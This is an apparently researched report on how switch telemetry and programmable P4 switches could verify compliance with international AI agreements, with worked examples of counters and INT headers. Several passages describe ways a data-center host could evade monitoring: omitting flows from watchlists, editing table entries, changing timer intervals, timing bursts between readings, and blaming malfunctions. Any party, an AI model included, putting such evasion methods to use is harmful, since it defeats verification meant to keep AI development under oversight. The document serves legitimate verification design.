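# In-band network telemetry and programmable switches for monitoring AI computation

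## What are switch telemetry and programmable switches, and why would an AI treaty use them?

A network switch receives data on one cable and forwards it on another. Switch telemetry consists of measurements a switch makes of its own work, such as how much traffic crossed each port and how long that traffic waited. With in-band network telemetry (INT), the switch takes these measurements for individual packets as they pass and either writes them into the packet or sends them separately to a monitoring system. The owner of a programmable switch can change how it handles and measures packets by loading new software, often written in a language called P4.

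Network operators use these tools to find congestion and faults. Governments that agreed to limit AI development could also use them to check each other's data centers, because the switches there carry the data that thousands of AI chips exchange while they work on one model. A treaty could require a data center's owner to keep switch records, or to run a switch program that a foreign inspector has written or approved.

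### The journey of one packet

Suppose a company trains a language model on several thousand AI chips, with a full copy of the model on each group of chips. Each copy processes different text and computes gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight in the model. Before the next training step, the copies have to add their gradients together. This is a collective operation, a data exchange among a whole set of chips, and nearly every chip sends data at about the same moment.

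A network card next to the AI chip splits the gradient data into packets. Each packet has a payload, which is a slice of the data (often up to 4,096 bytes), and a much shorter header in front, which contains the sender's and receiver's addresses and a sequence number. An Ethernet cluster usually sends these packets using RoCE (remote direct memory access over Ethernet), which lets one chip's network card write directly into another chip's memory without involving either server's operating system. InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet, also supports such direct writes but uses its own switches.

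The cable from the network card runs to a leaf switch, which connects the servers in one or a few racks. The leaf switch reads the packet's header, looks up the destination in a table and finds that it is elsewhere in the cluster, so it sends the packet up to a spine switch, one of a second tier of switches that connect the leaf switches. Several spine switches can reach the destination, and the leaf switch commonly picks one by a calculation on the header. If other packets are waiting for the same output port, the packet joins a queue in the switch's memory. At 400 gigabits per second, a full-size packet takes only about 80 nanoseconds to send, but a thousand such packets ahead of it delay it by about 80 microseconds. The spine switch repeats these steps and sends the packet down to a second leaf switch, which delivers it to the receiving chip's network card.

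The data plane handles every per-packet step described above, and consists mostly of one integrated circuit, the forwarding chip. The control plane is the software that fills the forwarding tables and reads the counters. It runs on an ordinary processor in the switch, and often on central servers too. Conventional monitoring reads counters through the control plane every few seconds, while INT collects its records in the data plane, as fast as the switch forwards packets.

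Training a large AI model generates heavy network traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that the gradients of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, total about 1.34 terabytes per training step. At 4,096 bytes per packet, a single node (a server or rack that works as a unit) would send about 330 million packets and receive as many, perhaps every ten seconds.

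The packet above crossed the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks. Two chips in the same server or rack normally exchange data over the scale-up network, whose links are faster and often copper (NVIDIA's NVLink is the best-known example). This traffic may never reach a leaf switch. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that Google can join more than 9,000 of its TPU chips in one pod before it needs a scale-out network. A frontier training run could then take place entirely inside the pod, without crossing any monitored scale-out link.

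### What the inspector wants, and what the host wants to keep

Papers on verifying AI agreements describe two main parties. The host, which most papers call the prover, is the state or company that owns and runs the data center. The inspector, or verifier, checks whether the host keeps the agreement. The host declares which models its chips trained or ran, with what code and on what data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the inspector's job into four questions. Did the declared computation take place as described? Did it comply with the rules? Did the known data centers do anything else on a large scale? Do unknown data centers exist? Here, "large scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

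Switch records can help answer the first and third questions. They cannot show whether a truthfully declared model is dangerous, and a switch in a known building gives no evidence about an unknown building. These gaps limit what any network method can achieve alone because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a rational cheater would exploit whichever question the inspector answers worst.

The host has good reason to refuse the simplest solution, which is to show the inspector everything. Model weights, training methods and customers' data are worth stealing, and the inspector may work for a rival government. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this tension between transparency and security as the central political difficulty of some agreements. So the inspector needs evidence that the declaration is true and complete,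 but has to get it without learning these secrets.

Most of these designs would be hopeless if they had to make cheating impossible. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a lower bar. He borrows the "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: a party that will cheat if it expects to go unnoticed and otherwise will not. Such a host stays honest as long as

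probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Random checks are powerful under this assumption because the inspector needs to catch only one instance. If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing a continuing violation, the host has about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection after 300 checks.

That calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Cankaya concedes that a host can build a replica of the monitoring equipment and rehearse an attack in secret until it works. A host that has learned to falsify one switch's records can probably falsify those of every identical switch, which would reduce the 300 checks to roughly one. He also raises what he calls the attribution problem, which is that a mismatch in the evidence does not show whether the cause was fraud or a malfunction. A host could easily blame a malfunction, because switches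 drop packets and lose monitoring messages in ordinary operation. Inspectors who treat every gap as a violation will wreck the agreement, but they will deter nobody by accepting every excuse. Cankaya proposes a period of testing to learn the normal error rate, followed by an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches beyond that rate, though he does not work out the procedure.

### Network monitoring in the published proposals

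Network monitoring came into this literature recently. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, from satellite images and customs data to reports by the AI chips themselves, but does not include network monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), MIRI's review of the field, singles out limits on interconnect bandwidth as especially promising. Its example is 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that goes into and out of a language model in use, but it is far too slow for training gradients. The inspector would need physical access to the equipment but no access to the host's code.

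Baker and colleagues give the network a more ambitious role, as one of six layers of verification that could each in principle be enough on its own if fully developed: security features in the AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A network tap is a device separate from the switch that copies the traffic on a link. In their sketch, taps would log random samples of what the chips send and receive, and trusted computers would compare the samples with the declaration. They say that proving from captured traffic that the cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem. An appendix lists switches, network cards and InfiniBand connections as places to tap, because links at this level carry only about 100 gigabytes per second, compared with terabytes per second between neighbouring chips. The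 inspector's equipment could attach at the switch, but the sketch does not use the switch's own records.

One of the schemes Harack and colleagues propose for regulating AI in data centers also relies on added equipment. It calls for narrow-purpose verification hardware on site and a separate data center, verified by both sides, that can run confidential checks. They believe this could be ready within a few years, given serious effort. They also assume, pessimistically, that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would mean monitoring has to cover small data centers too.

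Work from 2026 has moved toward devices and prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap that sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic (short codes that commit the host to the data without disclosing it). Mutually untrusted processors compute the same hashes as a cross-check. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes putting a traffic limiter on the uplink of each group of chips. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes starting with counters that AI chips already provide and adding taps later.

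The prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin comes closest to an inspector's telemetry program. The host installs the inspector's small monitoring program on its servers, and the program reports how many bytes and packets pass between them. On two servers with four AI chips in all, a training job averaged about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, and a job that answered users' requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. A production cluster has far more chips, but a 100,000-fold difference leaves room for considerable error. The weakness is that the program runs on the host's machines, so the host controls the whole measurement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable".

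None of these proposals would put an inspector's program into the host's switches, and as of October 2026 no other publication appears to set out such a scheme in detail. The nearest precedent is NetWarden, which Cankaya discusses. Researchers at Rice University built it by reprogramming a Tofino, a programmable forwarding chip, to erase hidden messages from packet headers and packet timing. Cankaya regards it as probably the most advanced device of its kind, but still expects a treaty to need a custom-built circuit instead. For his taps, he wants logic that nobody can reprogram. *Programmable & Trustworthy Data Paths for Sovereign Network Services* is also related. It combines programmable data planes with INT so that governments and companies can keep control of their own data infrastructure, whereas a treaty inspector would be a foreigner in someone else's data center. Any judgment on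 inspector-written switch programs is therefore an inference from how programmable switches behave and from related work on taps and bandwidth limits.

### The case for switches, and the trouble with them

Using switches for monitoring is still attractive because they are already in place and every packet on the scale-out network goes through them, whereas taps have to be bought, vetted and fitted. Some switches also produce relevant records today. According to NVIDIA, telemetry from the switches in its Spectrum-X line for AI clusters may include the routing decisions actually made. Switches are also attractive for monitoring copper links. An optical splitter can copy the light in a glass fiber, but no passive device can copy the signal on a fast copper link, and Cankaya observes that switches are among the few places where the traffic on such links exists as plain digital bits. However,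 copying those bits out of the switch would require a modified chip and the help of its maker.

The data plane also has an advantage in timing. The monitor in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype reads its counters every 15 seconds, but a gradient exchange can finish in milliseconds. They warn that a host could fit its bursts between two readings and escape the alarm on traffic rate, though a second alarm on total volume, set at 2 gigabytes per hour, would still go off. The data plane can record each packet as it passes, which leaves no such gap. If the forwarding chip is programmable, the parties could also change what it records when the rules change or someone discovers a new evasion method, without replacing equipment.

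Such records are closer in content to bandwidth measurements than to taps, because they describe the traffic and omit the payload. This suits a host with secrets to protect, but it also limits what the records can prove. Cankaya argues that coarse totals, such as the share of computing time spent on training, would not be enough to catch covert development or deployment. He considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Packet records look better suited to an agreement about whether large training runs take place than to one about how people use the models afterwards.

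The main problem is that the host owns the switches. It holds the administrator's password, runs the control plane and can swap the hardware overnight, so a telemetry report from such a switch is in effect the host's report on itself. Cankaya's list of things that a party should never trust, even after inspection, includes every information-processing chip that the party's own side did not fabricate and assemble. By that rule, the inspector would have no reason to trust the chip even after writing the whole program that runs on it. The host, in turn, would worry that the program could read, copy or block the whole cluster's traffic. The usual technical answer to the inspector's doubt is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about the software it has loaded, but the signing key would sit inside the host's own switch.

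## How does a programmable switch run a program on every packet?

A programmable forwarding chip contains a row of small processing units, called stages, and every packet's header passes through them in the same order. Each stage performs a few simple operations on a header, then passes it on as the next packet's header arrives. The program sets what each stage does but cannot hold a header back for more work. This restriction determines most of what an inspector's program could measure.

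The design dates from 2013. Switch chips then had four to eight lookup tables, and the manufacturer permanently fixed their sizes and order, so a new kind of header often required a new chip. In *Forwarding Metamorphosis*, Bosshart, Gibb and colleagues (2013) designed a chip whose owner could redefine the headers, tables and actions. They did not manufacture it, but they estimated that the flexibility would add less than 20 percent to the cost of a fixed chip. In *P4*, Bosshart, Daly and colleagues (2013) then proposed a language for programming such chips. Intel's Tofino made a programmable chip available to ordinary buyers, and most published experiments run on it.

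### The path through the chip

A packet first enters the parser, which reads the headers at the front. A P4 program describes the parser as a series of steps: read the Ethernet header, then read the IP header if the Ethernet type field indicates an IP packet, and so on. The parser copies the fields it finds into a fixed set of slots called the packet header vector, and adds information that the packet does not contain, such as its arrival port and time. The payload stays in a buffer that the program cannot access.

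The header vector then enters the ingress stages, which contain match-action tables. A table compares chosen fields with its entries, and the matching entry selects an action. For example, an entry for destination 10.0.3.7 might send the packet through port 12. Exact comparisons use ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM). Comparisons with wildcards use a memory called TCAM, which checks all entries at once but needs three times as many transistors per bit as SRAM (Chang, Dogga and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling IP Lookup to Large Databases using the CRAM Lens*).

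Stages also contain registers. *Verifiable Traffic Control with Compact Data Structures in the Data Plane* (Pan, 2025) explains that only the control plane can write table entries, whereas passing packets can change a register. The register keeps its value after the packet has gone, so a monitoring program can use it to keep a running count.

After the last ingress stage, a deparser reattaches the modified header to the payload. The packet then waits in a queue in the traffic manager, which does not run P4 code. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (Wang, Pan and Appel, 2024) describes Tofino's traffic manager as a group of engines that an operator can configure but not reprogram. From the queue, the packet normally passes through a second parser, the egress stages and a second deparser before leaving the switch.

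A program can count packets at ingress, before the queue, or at egress, after it. Only the ingress count includes packets that the traffic manager later drops. If the egress stages need a result from the ingress stages, the program has to attach it to the packet as extra bytes. *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion* (2026) points out that these bytes use buffer space and internal bandwidth for every packet.

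### Why the speed is constant and loops are impossible

The 2013 design runs at one billion clock cycles per second and can accept a new header in each cycle. Its 64 ports, at 10 gigabits per second each, can deliver at most 960 million packets per second, even if every packet is as small as possible, so the design can keep up. AI traffic is easier to handle because its packets are large. Tofino 2 can forward up to 12.8 terabits per second, or about 390 million packets of 4,096 bytes per second.

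Each stage must finish in a fixed number of cycles, so a program that fits the chip runs at full speed however complicated it is. P4 has no general loops in the match-action part, because a header that looped an unknown number of times would block the headers behind it. The parser is separate hardware and can repeat a step, up to 256 times in Tofino according to Wang and colleagues.

Space on the chip therefore limits the length of a program. An operation that needs the result of another must sit in a later stage, so the longest chain of such dependencies sets the minimum number of stages. Tofino 1 has 12 stages in each pipeline and Tofino 2 has 20. A program that needs more stages can send packets through the pipeline again, which is called recirculation. Chang and colleagues did this with an address-lookup program that needed 30 stages on Tofino 2, and recirculation halved the number of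 ports they could use. A company that bought its switches to connect AI chips would be very unlikely to give up half its ports for monitoring.

Some chips replace the fixed row with a pool of processors that share memory. *Multitenant In-Network Acceleration with SwitchVM* (Khashab, Rashelbach and Silberstein, 2024) puts NVIDIA's Spectrum switches in this group. These chips can perform operations in any order, but they also cannot guarantee full speed for a program that exceeds their limits.

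### A worked example: bytes per pair in 10-millisecond windows

Suppose the inspector wants to know how many bytes each server sends to each other server in every 10-millisecond window. This is 1,500 times finer than the 15-second readings in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. With 256 possible senders and 256 possible receivers, there are 65,536 pairs. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

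```
register current_window                        // one number
register bytes_even[65536], bytes_odd[65536]   // 8 bytes per slot

for each packet:
    if it is a timer packet:                   // one every 10 milliseconds
        add 1 to current_window
        discard the packet
    otherwise:
        pair = last 8 bits of ip.source, then last 8 bits of ip.destination
        if current_window is even:
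            add ip.length to bytes_even[pair]
        otherwise:
            add ip.length to bytes_odd[pair]
        look up ip.destination in the forwarding table
```

The chip cannot divide, so the program uses timer packets to mark 10-millisecond windows instead of dividing the arrival time by 10 milliseconds. It could drop the last 23 bits of a time in nanoseconds, but the windows would then be about 8.4 milliseconds long. Tofino's built-in packet generator can produce the timer packets. Wang and colleagues used it to inject a packet every 10 milliseconds in a firewall program, which needed a regular signal to clear old records.

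The program has two sets of counters so that the control plane can read and clear one set while the other fills. Each set takes 65,536 × 8 bytes = 512 KiB, so both need 1 MiB. Chang and colleagues give figures for Tofino 2 that imply about 25 megabytes of SRAM in each pipeline (480 TCAM blocks of 512 entries at 44 bits, and 19 times as much SRAM as TCAM). The counters would take about 4 percent of that. However, the chip divides its memory among the stages, and 1 MiB is about four-fifths of one stage's share, so the two sets would probably have to go in different stages.

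Finding the right counter can take more memory than the counter itself. *Ofan* (2026), which spreads AI-training traffic evenly across a network, includes a Tofino 1 program that reads and updates a register for every packet. The program uses 6.7 percent of the SRAM, mostly for a table that translates addresses into register positions. The example above avoids such a table by taking the position directly from the addresses, which works only if the host numbers its servers in order. A program could instead compute the position with a hash function, but then some pairs would share a counter. With 10,000 active pairs, each would have about a 14 percent chance of sharing a counter. The total over all counters would still be right, but the figures for some pairs would be too high.

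Memory becomes an obstacle in larger clusters because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of servers. For 4,096 servers there are almost 17 million pairs, and one window would take 128 MiB. A leaf switch connected to 64 of those servers needs to count only what those 64 send, which takes 2 MiB per window.

If even that is too much, a program can use an approximate structure such as a count-min sketch, in which many pairs share several counters. Pan notes that the sketch can overstate a count but never understate it. An inspector looking for hidden traffic would prefer overcounting, although it would cause some false alarms.

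The control plane also has to read the counts off the chip. Reading 512 KiB every 10 milliseconds means moving about 52 megabytes per second from each pipeline. A typical Tofino has four pipelines, each serving some of the ports, and they share no registers, so the total is about 210 megabytes per second. Whether the control plane can keep up depends on the switch's processor and its connection to the forwarding chip. Tofino programs can also send the control plane small messages, which *MPLS Network Actions* (2024) calls digests. An inspector could limit these to pairs whose counts exceed an agreed threshold.

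The separate pipelines also complicate adding up the counts. A server with one connection to a leaf switch always sends through the same pipeline, so that pipeline has the complete count of the server's outgoing traffic. Traffic coming down from several spine switches can enter through several pipelines, each of which counts only its own part, so software outside the forwarding chip has to add up the partial counts.

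### How a program reaches the chip

The programmer writes P4 source code, and the vendor's compiler translates it for a particular chip. According to the P4 paper by Bosshart and colleagues, the compiler works out the dependencies between tables, then assigns the tables to the chip's stages. If the program does not fit, the programmer has to shorten it. The compiler produces a binary file, which a driver running on the switch's ordinary processor loads into the forwarding chip. The table entries come last, and the control plane can change them while traffic flows.

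Khashab and colleagues observe that installing a new program on existing switches such as Tofino disrupts all traffic through the switch, while changing table entries does not. In *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification*, Zhu, Chen and Kim (2025) cite a disruption on Tofino as short as about 50 milliseconds per program change. That is only five windows in the byte-counting example, but a training job waiting for gradients would be delayed at every switch that the inspector updates.

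Zhu and colleagues avoid the interruption by loading one general program for classifying data and switching between classification models by replacing table entries. An inspector program could work the same way. The parties would approve it once and later change which addresses it counts by updating table entries.

The host's control plane writes those entries. If the program uses a table to decide which traffic to count, the host could hide traffic by removing its range of addresses from the table, without changing the approved program. The inspector would therefore need to check the entries as well as the program, and checking either one raises the problem of proving what a switch has loaded.

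On a fixed-function switch, the operator can only configure functions that the manufacturer built in. The operator may be able to turn on a counter, choose a port or set how often the switch samples packets. But if the manufacturer did not provide byte counts for each pair in 10-millisecond windows, the operator cannot add them by changing settings. For such a chip, the compiler can only check whether the chip already supports the P4 program. A treaty that required an "inspector program" on these switches would therefore, in practice, require a list of settings.

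Even a programmable chip's behavior depends partly on its settings. In the example, the packet generator is a configurable engine outside the P4 code. If the host set its interval to 20 milliseconds, the program would run as written, but every count would cover twice the agreed time. A host could do this to make short bursts of traffic harder to detect. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues argue that checking a P4 program alone cannot establish how the whole switch behaves.

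The inspector would also want to confirm that the binary came from the approved source code, which requires access to the compiler. A later reply in the forum thread *Intel(r) Tofino(tm) Family, TNA, and P4Studio questions* (2022) reports that Intel no longer sells Tofino or Tofino 2 but has released much of their software. The released code can compile P4 programs and run them on a simulated chip, although it lacks some of the software for operating a real one. An inspector could therefore compile and test a Tofino program without relying on the host.

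### What switch programs cannot do

The parser can read only a small part of each packet. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (Singh, Acharya and Kwon, 2025) explains that it takes fixed-length slices from fixed positions, so it cannot handle formats with optional or reordered fields. It works well for RoCE headers because the addresses, operation type and sequence number are at predictable positions within roughly the first 70 bytes. A full RoCE payload does not fit in the header vector, which in the 2013 design holds 512 bytes, an eighth of the payload's size.

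Researchers have worked around this limit by copying a packet, sending the copy through the chip repeatedly and cutting one byte off its payload for inspection on each pass. A full RoCE payload would need 4,096 passes. Singh and colleagues report that a program that searches payloads for strings reaches 10 to 100 gigabits per second, whereas a single port in an AI cluster may carry 400. A switch program therefore cannot feasibly inspect every payload in a busy cluster or tell gradients from other data by their content.

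Even without reading a packet's payload, a program can copy the entire packet to another port, so a malicious inspector program could still leak model weights if someone collected the copies.

The switch's arithmetic is also limited. According to Pan, it supports operations such as addition and bitwise operations, but lacks others, including division, remainders and floating-point arithmetic. Programs can sometimes work around these limits by using powers of two. Wang and colleagues verified a program that reports selected header fields from every 1,024th packet. It doesn't need to compute a remainder because the last ten bits of a packet counter return to zero every 1,024 packets. A packet can also usually access only one location in each register array, so the program cannot search through a list or sort it. More demanding analysis has to run elsewhere. The system in *Where to Sample* (2024)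 computes simple traffic features in the switch and runs its machine-learning model on ordinary servers.

A programmable switch can perform cryptography, but slowly. Singh and colleagues cite an implementation of the AES cipher that recirculates packets and encrypts 10.92 gigabits per second with a 128-bit key, or 7.37 with a 256-bit key. A single 400-gigabit port is about 37 times faster than the faster of these. The counts in the example total about 1.7 gigabits per second across four pipelines, so a switch might be able to encrypt them before they reach the control plane. This would help the inspector only if the host could not extract the key from its own chip.

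A switch program has no access to the AI chips, so it cannot read their memory or count their calculations. A chip that computes for a minute without sending anything looks the same from the switch as an idle one.

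## How does a packet collect a record of its path, delay and queues?

When the switches on a route write their INT measurements into a packet, the last switch receives a list of where the packet has been, how long each switch held it and how much traffic was waiting ahead of it. The last switch removes the list, sends it to a monitoring system and delivers the packet in its original form.

Switches from different makers can build such a list only if they share a format. The P4.org Applications Working Group, an industry group connected with the P4 language, released the first version of a shared format in 2015. Version 2.1, the *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* (2020), has contributions from Alibaba, Arista, Cisco, Dell, Intel, Marvell and three other organizations. Broadcom and NVIDIA, which make many of the switch chips in AI clusters, are not among them.

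### Who decides which packets to record

The first device on the route, usually the sender's leaf switch, is the INT source, which chooses which packets to monitor and what to measure. The transit switches follow its instructions. The INT sink, usually the receiver's leaf switch, removes everything INT has added to the packet. A device can have several of these roles at once, and the source normally records its own measurements too. Network cards and server software can also act as sources or sinks. The specification assumes that all these devices are trustworthy and belong to one operator, which an inspector could not assume.

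The source selects packets by matching their headers against a table called a flow watchlist. A flow is a set of packets with the same values in chosen header fields, such as all packets from one server to another. The host could hide traffic between two servers by leaving that pair off the watchlist, as it could with the tables of a counting program. The records of other packets would not show that any were missing.

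According to the Open Networking Foundation's *In-band Network Telemetry (INT)* (2021), a manual for its SD-Fabric switch software, the watchlist is empty by default, so the switches send no reports about flows or dropped packets. The operator can add particular ranges of addresses or cover all traffic with a single entry. A treaty would probably require the single entry, because an inspector can check it far more easily than a long list of addresses.

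### Three ways to deliver the measurements

In INT-XD (export data), each switch checks packets against its own watchlist and sends its measurements for any match directly to the monitoring system, without changing the packet. Engineers also call these reports postcards.

In INT-MX (embed instructions), the source adds a header that lists the measurements to take. Each switch reads the header and sends its own report. The header is normally 16 bytes, however many switches the packet crosses.

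In INT-MD (embed data), the original form of INT, each switch writes its measurements into the packet, which grows at every step. The sink then sends one report with the measurements from the whole route.

The modes also differ in how much work the monitoring system has to do. With XD or MX, a packet that crosses five switches can produce five separate reports, and the system has to work out which ones belong together. Each report contains a copy of the packet's headers, but successive packets between the same two network cards have very similar headers. In MX mode, the source can add a sequence number to the packet, which every switch then repeats in its report. With MD, the records arrive together and in order.

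With MD, a packet's records are lost if a switch drops the packet. The switch can send a separate report giving the reason for the drop, such as a full queue or a missing route, but only if the operator has turned that function on.

The source can also apply INT to copies of packets or to probes, which are packets it creates only for measurement. A flag in the header marks these packets so that the sink discards them after removing the records. This leaves the original packets unchanged but adds traffic to the network.

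### Inside the INT-MD header

A RoCE packet has an Ethernet header, an IP header and a UDP header, followed by RoCE's own header and the payload. INT-MD can insert its data directly after the UDP header:

```
Ethernet, IP and UDP headers
INT shim                 4 bytes
INT fixed header        12 bytes
record of last switch    same length for every switch
...
record of first switch
RoCE header and payload
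```

The shim contains the type of INT header and the total length of the INT data. RoCE packets normally go to UDP port 4791, but the source can replace this with a port number reserved for INT so that later switches look for the extra header. The shim can also store the original port number, which the sink then restores.

Leaf switches commonly include the port number in the calculation that chooses a spine switch, so changing the port is likely to send a packet with INT data along a different route from the rest of its flow. If the source records one packet in a thousand, the records may describe a route that the other 999 did not take. The specification also allows the source to mark the packet in the IP header and leave the port unchanged, which would be a better method for an inspector who wanted to sample packets.

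The fixed header contains the instruction bitmap, a row of 16 bits in which each bit requests one measurement:

| Bit | What each switch records | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Node ID, the number that identifies the switch | 4 |
| 1 | The ports by which the packet entered and left, usually physical ones | 4 |
| 2 | Hop latency, the time the packet spent in the switch | 4 |
| 3 | The queue's number and how full it was | 4 |
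| 4 | Time of arrival | 8 |
| 5 | Time of departure | 8 |
| 6 | A second pair of interfaces, such as the logical ones | 8 |
| 7 | How busy the outgoing link was | 4 |
| 8 | The number of a buffer shared by several queues, and how full it was | 4 |
| 15 | A correction that keeps the packet's existing checksum valid | 4 |

Bits 9 to 14 have no meaning yet. Bits 0 to 8 together request 48 bytes from each switch.

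Another field gives the length of each switch's record in units of 4 bytes, up to 31 units (124 bytes). Every switch must add a record of exactly this length or add nothing, so the monitoring system can divide the list into records without markers between them.

If a switch cannot supply one of the values, it sets every bit in that field to one, which marks the value as invalid. An inspector who found only ones in the queue field could not tell whether the chip was unable to measure the queue or the host had turned the measurement off. A treaty could list in advance which values each model of switch can supply, so that inspectors would know when a missing value needs an explanation.

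The remaining hop count limits the number of records. The source sets it to the maximum number of switches that may add a record, and each switch that adds one lowers the count by 1. A switch that receives a packet with a count of zero adds nothing and sets the E flag, for "maximum hop count exceeded". This prevents a packet caught in a loop from growing without limit. If the source sets the count too low, the list is cut short, but the E flag shows that this has happened.

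Every link has a maximum packet size, called the MTU, and a switch may not split a packet to make room for INT data. If a record doesn't fit, the switch can leave it out and set the M flag, which shows that at least one record is missing but does not identify the switch. An analyst with a map of the cabling may be able to identify it from the ports in the neighboring records. The switch can also make room by sending the records collected so far to the monitoring system early and removing them from the packet. Operators can avoid the problem by setting a larger MTU between the sources and the sinks than on the links from the servers.

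### Room for fields agreed in a treaty

The last 6 bytes of the fixed header are for operator-defined measurements. They contain a 16-bit number that identifies the set of definitions, a second bitmap of 16 instructions, and 16 flags. In one of the specification's examples, a gateway uses these bytes to add the hardware address of the device that sent the packet.

The parties to a treaty could in principle use the same mechanism by agreeing on an identifying number and defining fields such as the number of a declared training job. This idea is inferred from the format, as no published proposal appears to do this.

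An appendix to the INT specification lists further measurements that a later version might support, and two of them would be useful to an inspector. One is a running total of the bytes sent through a port. The inspector could subtract one reading from the next to learn how much traffic had left the port in between, including packets that were not on the watchlist. Occasional records would be enough for this, but they would give only a total for the port, not for each pair of servers.

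The other is a version number for the control plane's state. The control plane would change this number whenever it altered a forwarding table, for example, and each record would show the version in force. A host that removed entries to hide traffic might then leave a trace. But the host's own control plane would supply the number, so it would mainly reveal changes that the host made openly or by mistake.

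Fixed-function switches could fill the new fields only if their makers had built in the measurements. A switch that does not recognize the treaty's identifying number must either fill the treaty fields with ones or add no record at all. If it adds no record, the inspector would also lose the ordinary measurements from that switch.

### A worked example with five switches

Large clusters often have a third tier of switches, here called core switches, above the spine switches. A packet between distant servers then crosses five switches: leaf, spine, core, spine and leaf. If the source sets bits 0 to 5, it requests the node ID, ports, hop latency, queue and two timestamps.

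4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 32 bytes per switch

5 × 32 + 12 + 4 = 176 bytes in all

The five-switch total of 176 bytes is about 4.3 percent of a 4,096-byte payload. A packet that crossed only a leaf, a spine and another leaf would gain 112 bytes, or 2.7 percent. Adding an 8-byte treaty field to each record would raise the five-switch total to 216 bytes, or 5.3 percent. These figures apply only to packets the source selects. Whether recording every packet is practical for a cluster also depends on the volume of reports and on how RoCE equipment handles altered packets.

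The list might contain the following values, which are invented for illustration. The newest record comes first because each switch adds its record in front of the earlier ones. Times are in microseconds since the packet reached the first switch.

| Switch | In port | Out port | Hop latency | Packets in queue | Arrival | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 57 | 50 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
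| Spine 38 | 20 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| Core 7 | 4 | 11 | 41.8 | 500 | 2.0 | 43.8 |
| Spine 31 | 12 | 60 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Leaf 12 | 5 | 49 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

With a map of the cabling, an inspector could trace the packet from the server on port 5 of leaf switch 12 to the server on port 8 of leaf switch 57. The port numbers are better evidence than the addresses in the packet's header, because each port corresponds to a particular cable, while the host can give its servers any addresses it likes. The inspector could also check each link along the route, such as whether port 49 of leaf switch 12 leads to port 12 of spine switch 31. A missing record would leave a gap in the route.

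The packet spent almost all its time in core switch 7, where 500 packets were waiting. At 400 gigabits per second, 500 full-size packets take about 41 microseconds to send, which agrees with the recorded delay. The queue is indirect evidence of other traffic. If the host's declaration did not account for heavy traffic through that port, the inspector would have reason to ask about it, even if none of the waiting packets had been on the watchlist. But the record does not show who sent those packets, and an ordinary gradient exchange can also fill a queue.

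The hop latency should roughly equal the departure time minus the arrival time, so an operator could leave out the latency and save 20 bytes per packet. Including the latency gives the inspector a consistency check, but a weak one, because the same chip supplies all three numbers.

The list describes only one packet, so it omits the total amount of data that the two servers exchanged. Like every record from these switches, it also omits the payload and the scale-up traffic.

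### The same number can mean different things

The working group let switch makers decide exactly what many measurements mean. A switch may report queue occupancy in bytes, packets or cells, which are the blocks of memory in which a chip stores packets. The 500 full-size packets in the example amount to about 2 megabytes, while 500 cells of 256 bytes each would amount to 128 kilobytes, a sixteenth as much.

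Hop latency is the time the packet took to pass through the device, but the specification does not define exactly when timing starts and stops. Makers can also choose how to calculate link utilization. A moving average over a long period would smooth out a burst that a shorter average would show.

Each switch takes the two times from its own clock. In the example, the packet takes 0.2 microseconds to travel between switches. If the clock of spine switch 31 were one microsecond slow, the packet would appear to arrive there before it left leaf switch 12. The specification does not require synchronized clocks, so a treaty that relied on comparing times between switches would have to require them.

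The operator must therefore give the analyst a separate description of what each model of switch records. When the working group published version 2.1, it was developing a machine-readable format for these descriptions. An inspector who wants only the route can largely do without them, because a list of equipment and cables is enough to interpret node and port numbers. The inspector could compare queue and latency readings from two switches of the same model, but would have to convert the units before comparing different models.

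### What a telemetry report contains

The same working group's *Telemetry Report Format Specification* (2020) defines the reports that carry these records from the switches to the monitoring system. Each report is an ordinary UDP packet. Its first 8 bytes contain the switch's node ID and a sequence number, which lets the monitoring system detect missing reports. The measurements follow, normally with a copy of the beginning of the original packet.

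Three flags give the reason for the report: the packet matched the watchlist, the switch dropped a packet, or a queue was congested. One message can combine reports on several packets.

For the measurements in the worked example, an INT-XD report is about 120 bytes, including Ethernet, IP and UDP headers, so five switches would send about 600 bytes of reports for one packet. In INT-MD mode, the sink would send a single report of about 270 bytes.

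The copied part of the packet normally ends after the UDP header, which is enough to identify the sender and receiver by address. RoCE's operation type and sequence number are in the RoCE header that follows, so an inspector who wanted them would have to ask for a slightly longer copy, which the format has room for. The sequence number would also help match INT-XD reports from different switches, because it distinguishes one packet of a flow from the next.

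The working group did not define which events should trigger a report, so a switch may report every packet that matches the watchlist or only those whose route or delay has changed. Two switches could both follow the specification even if one sends a million times as many reports as the other.

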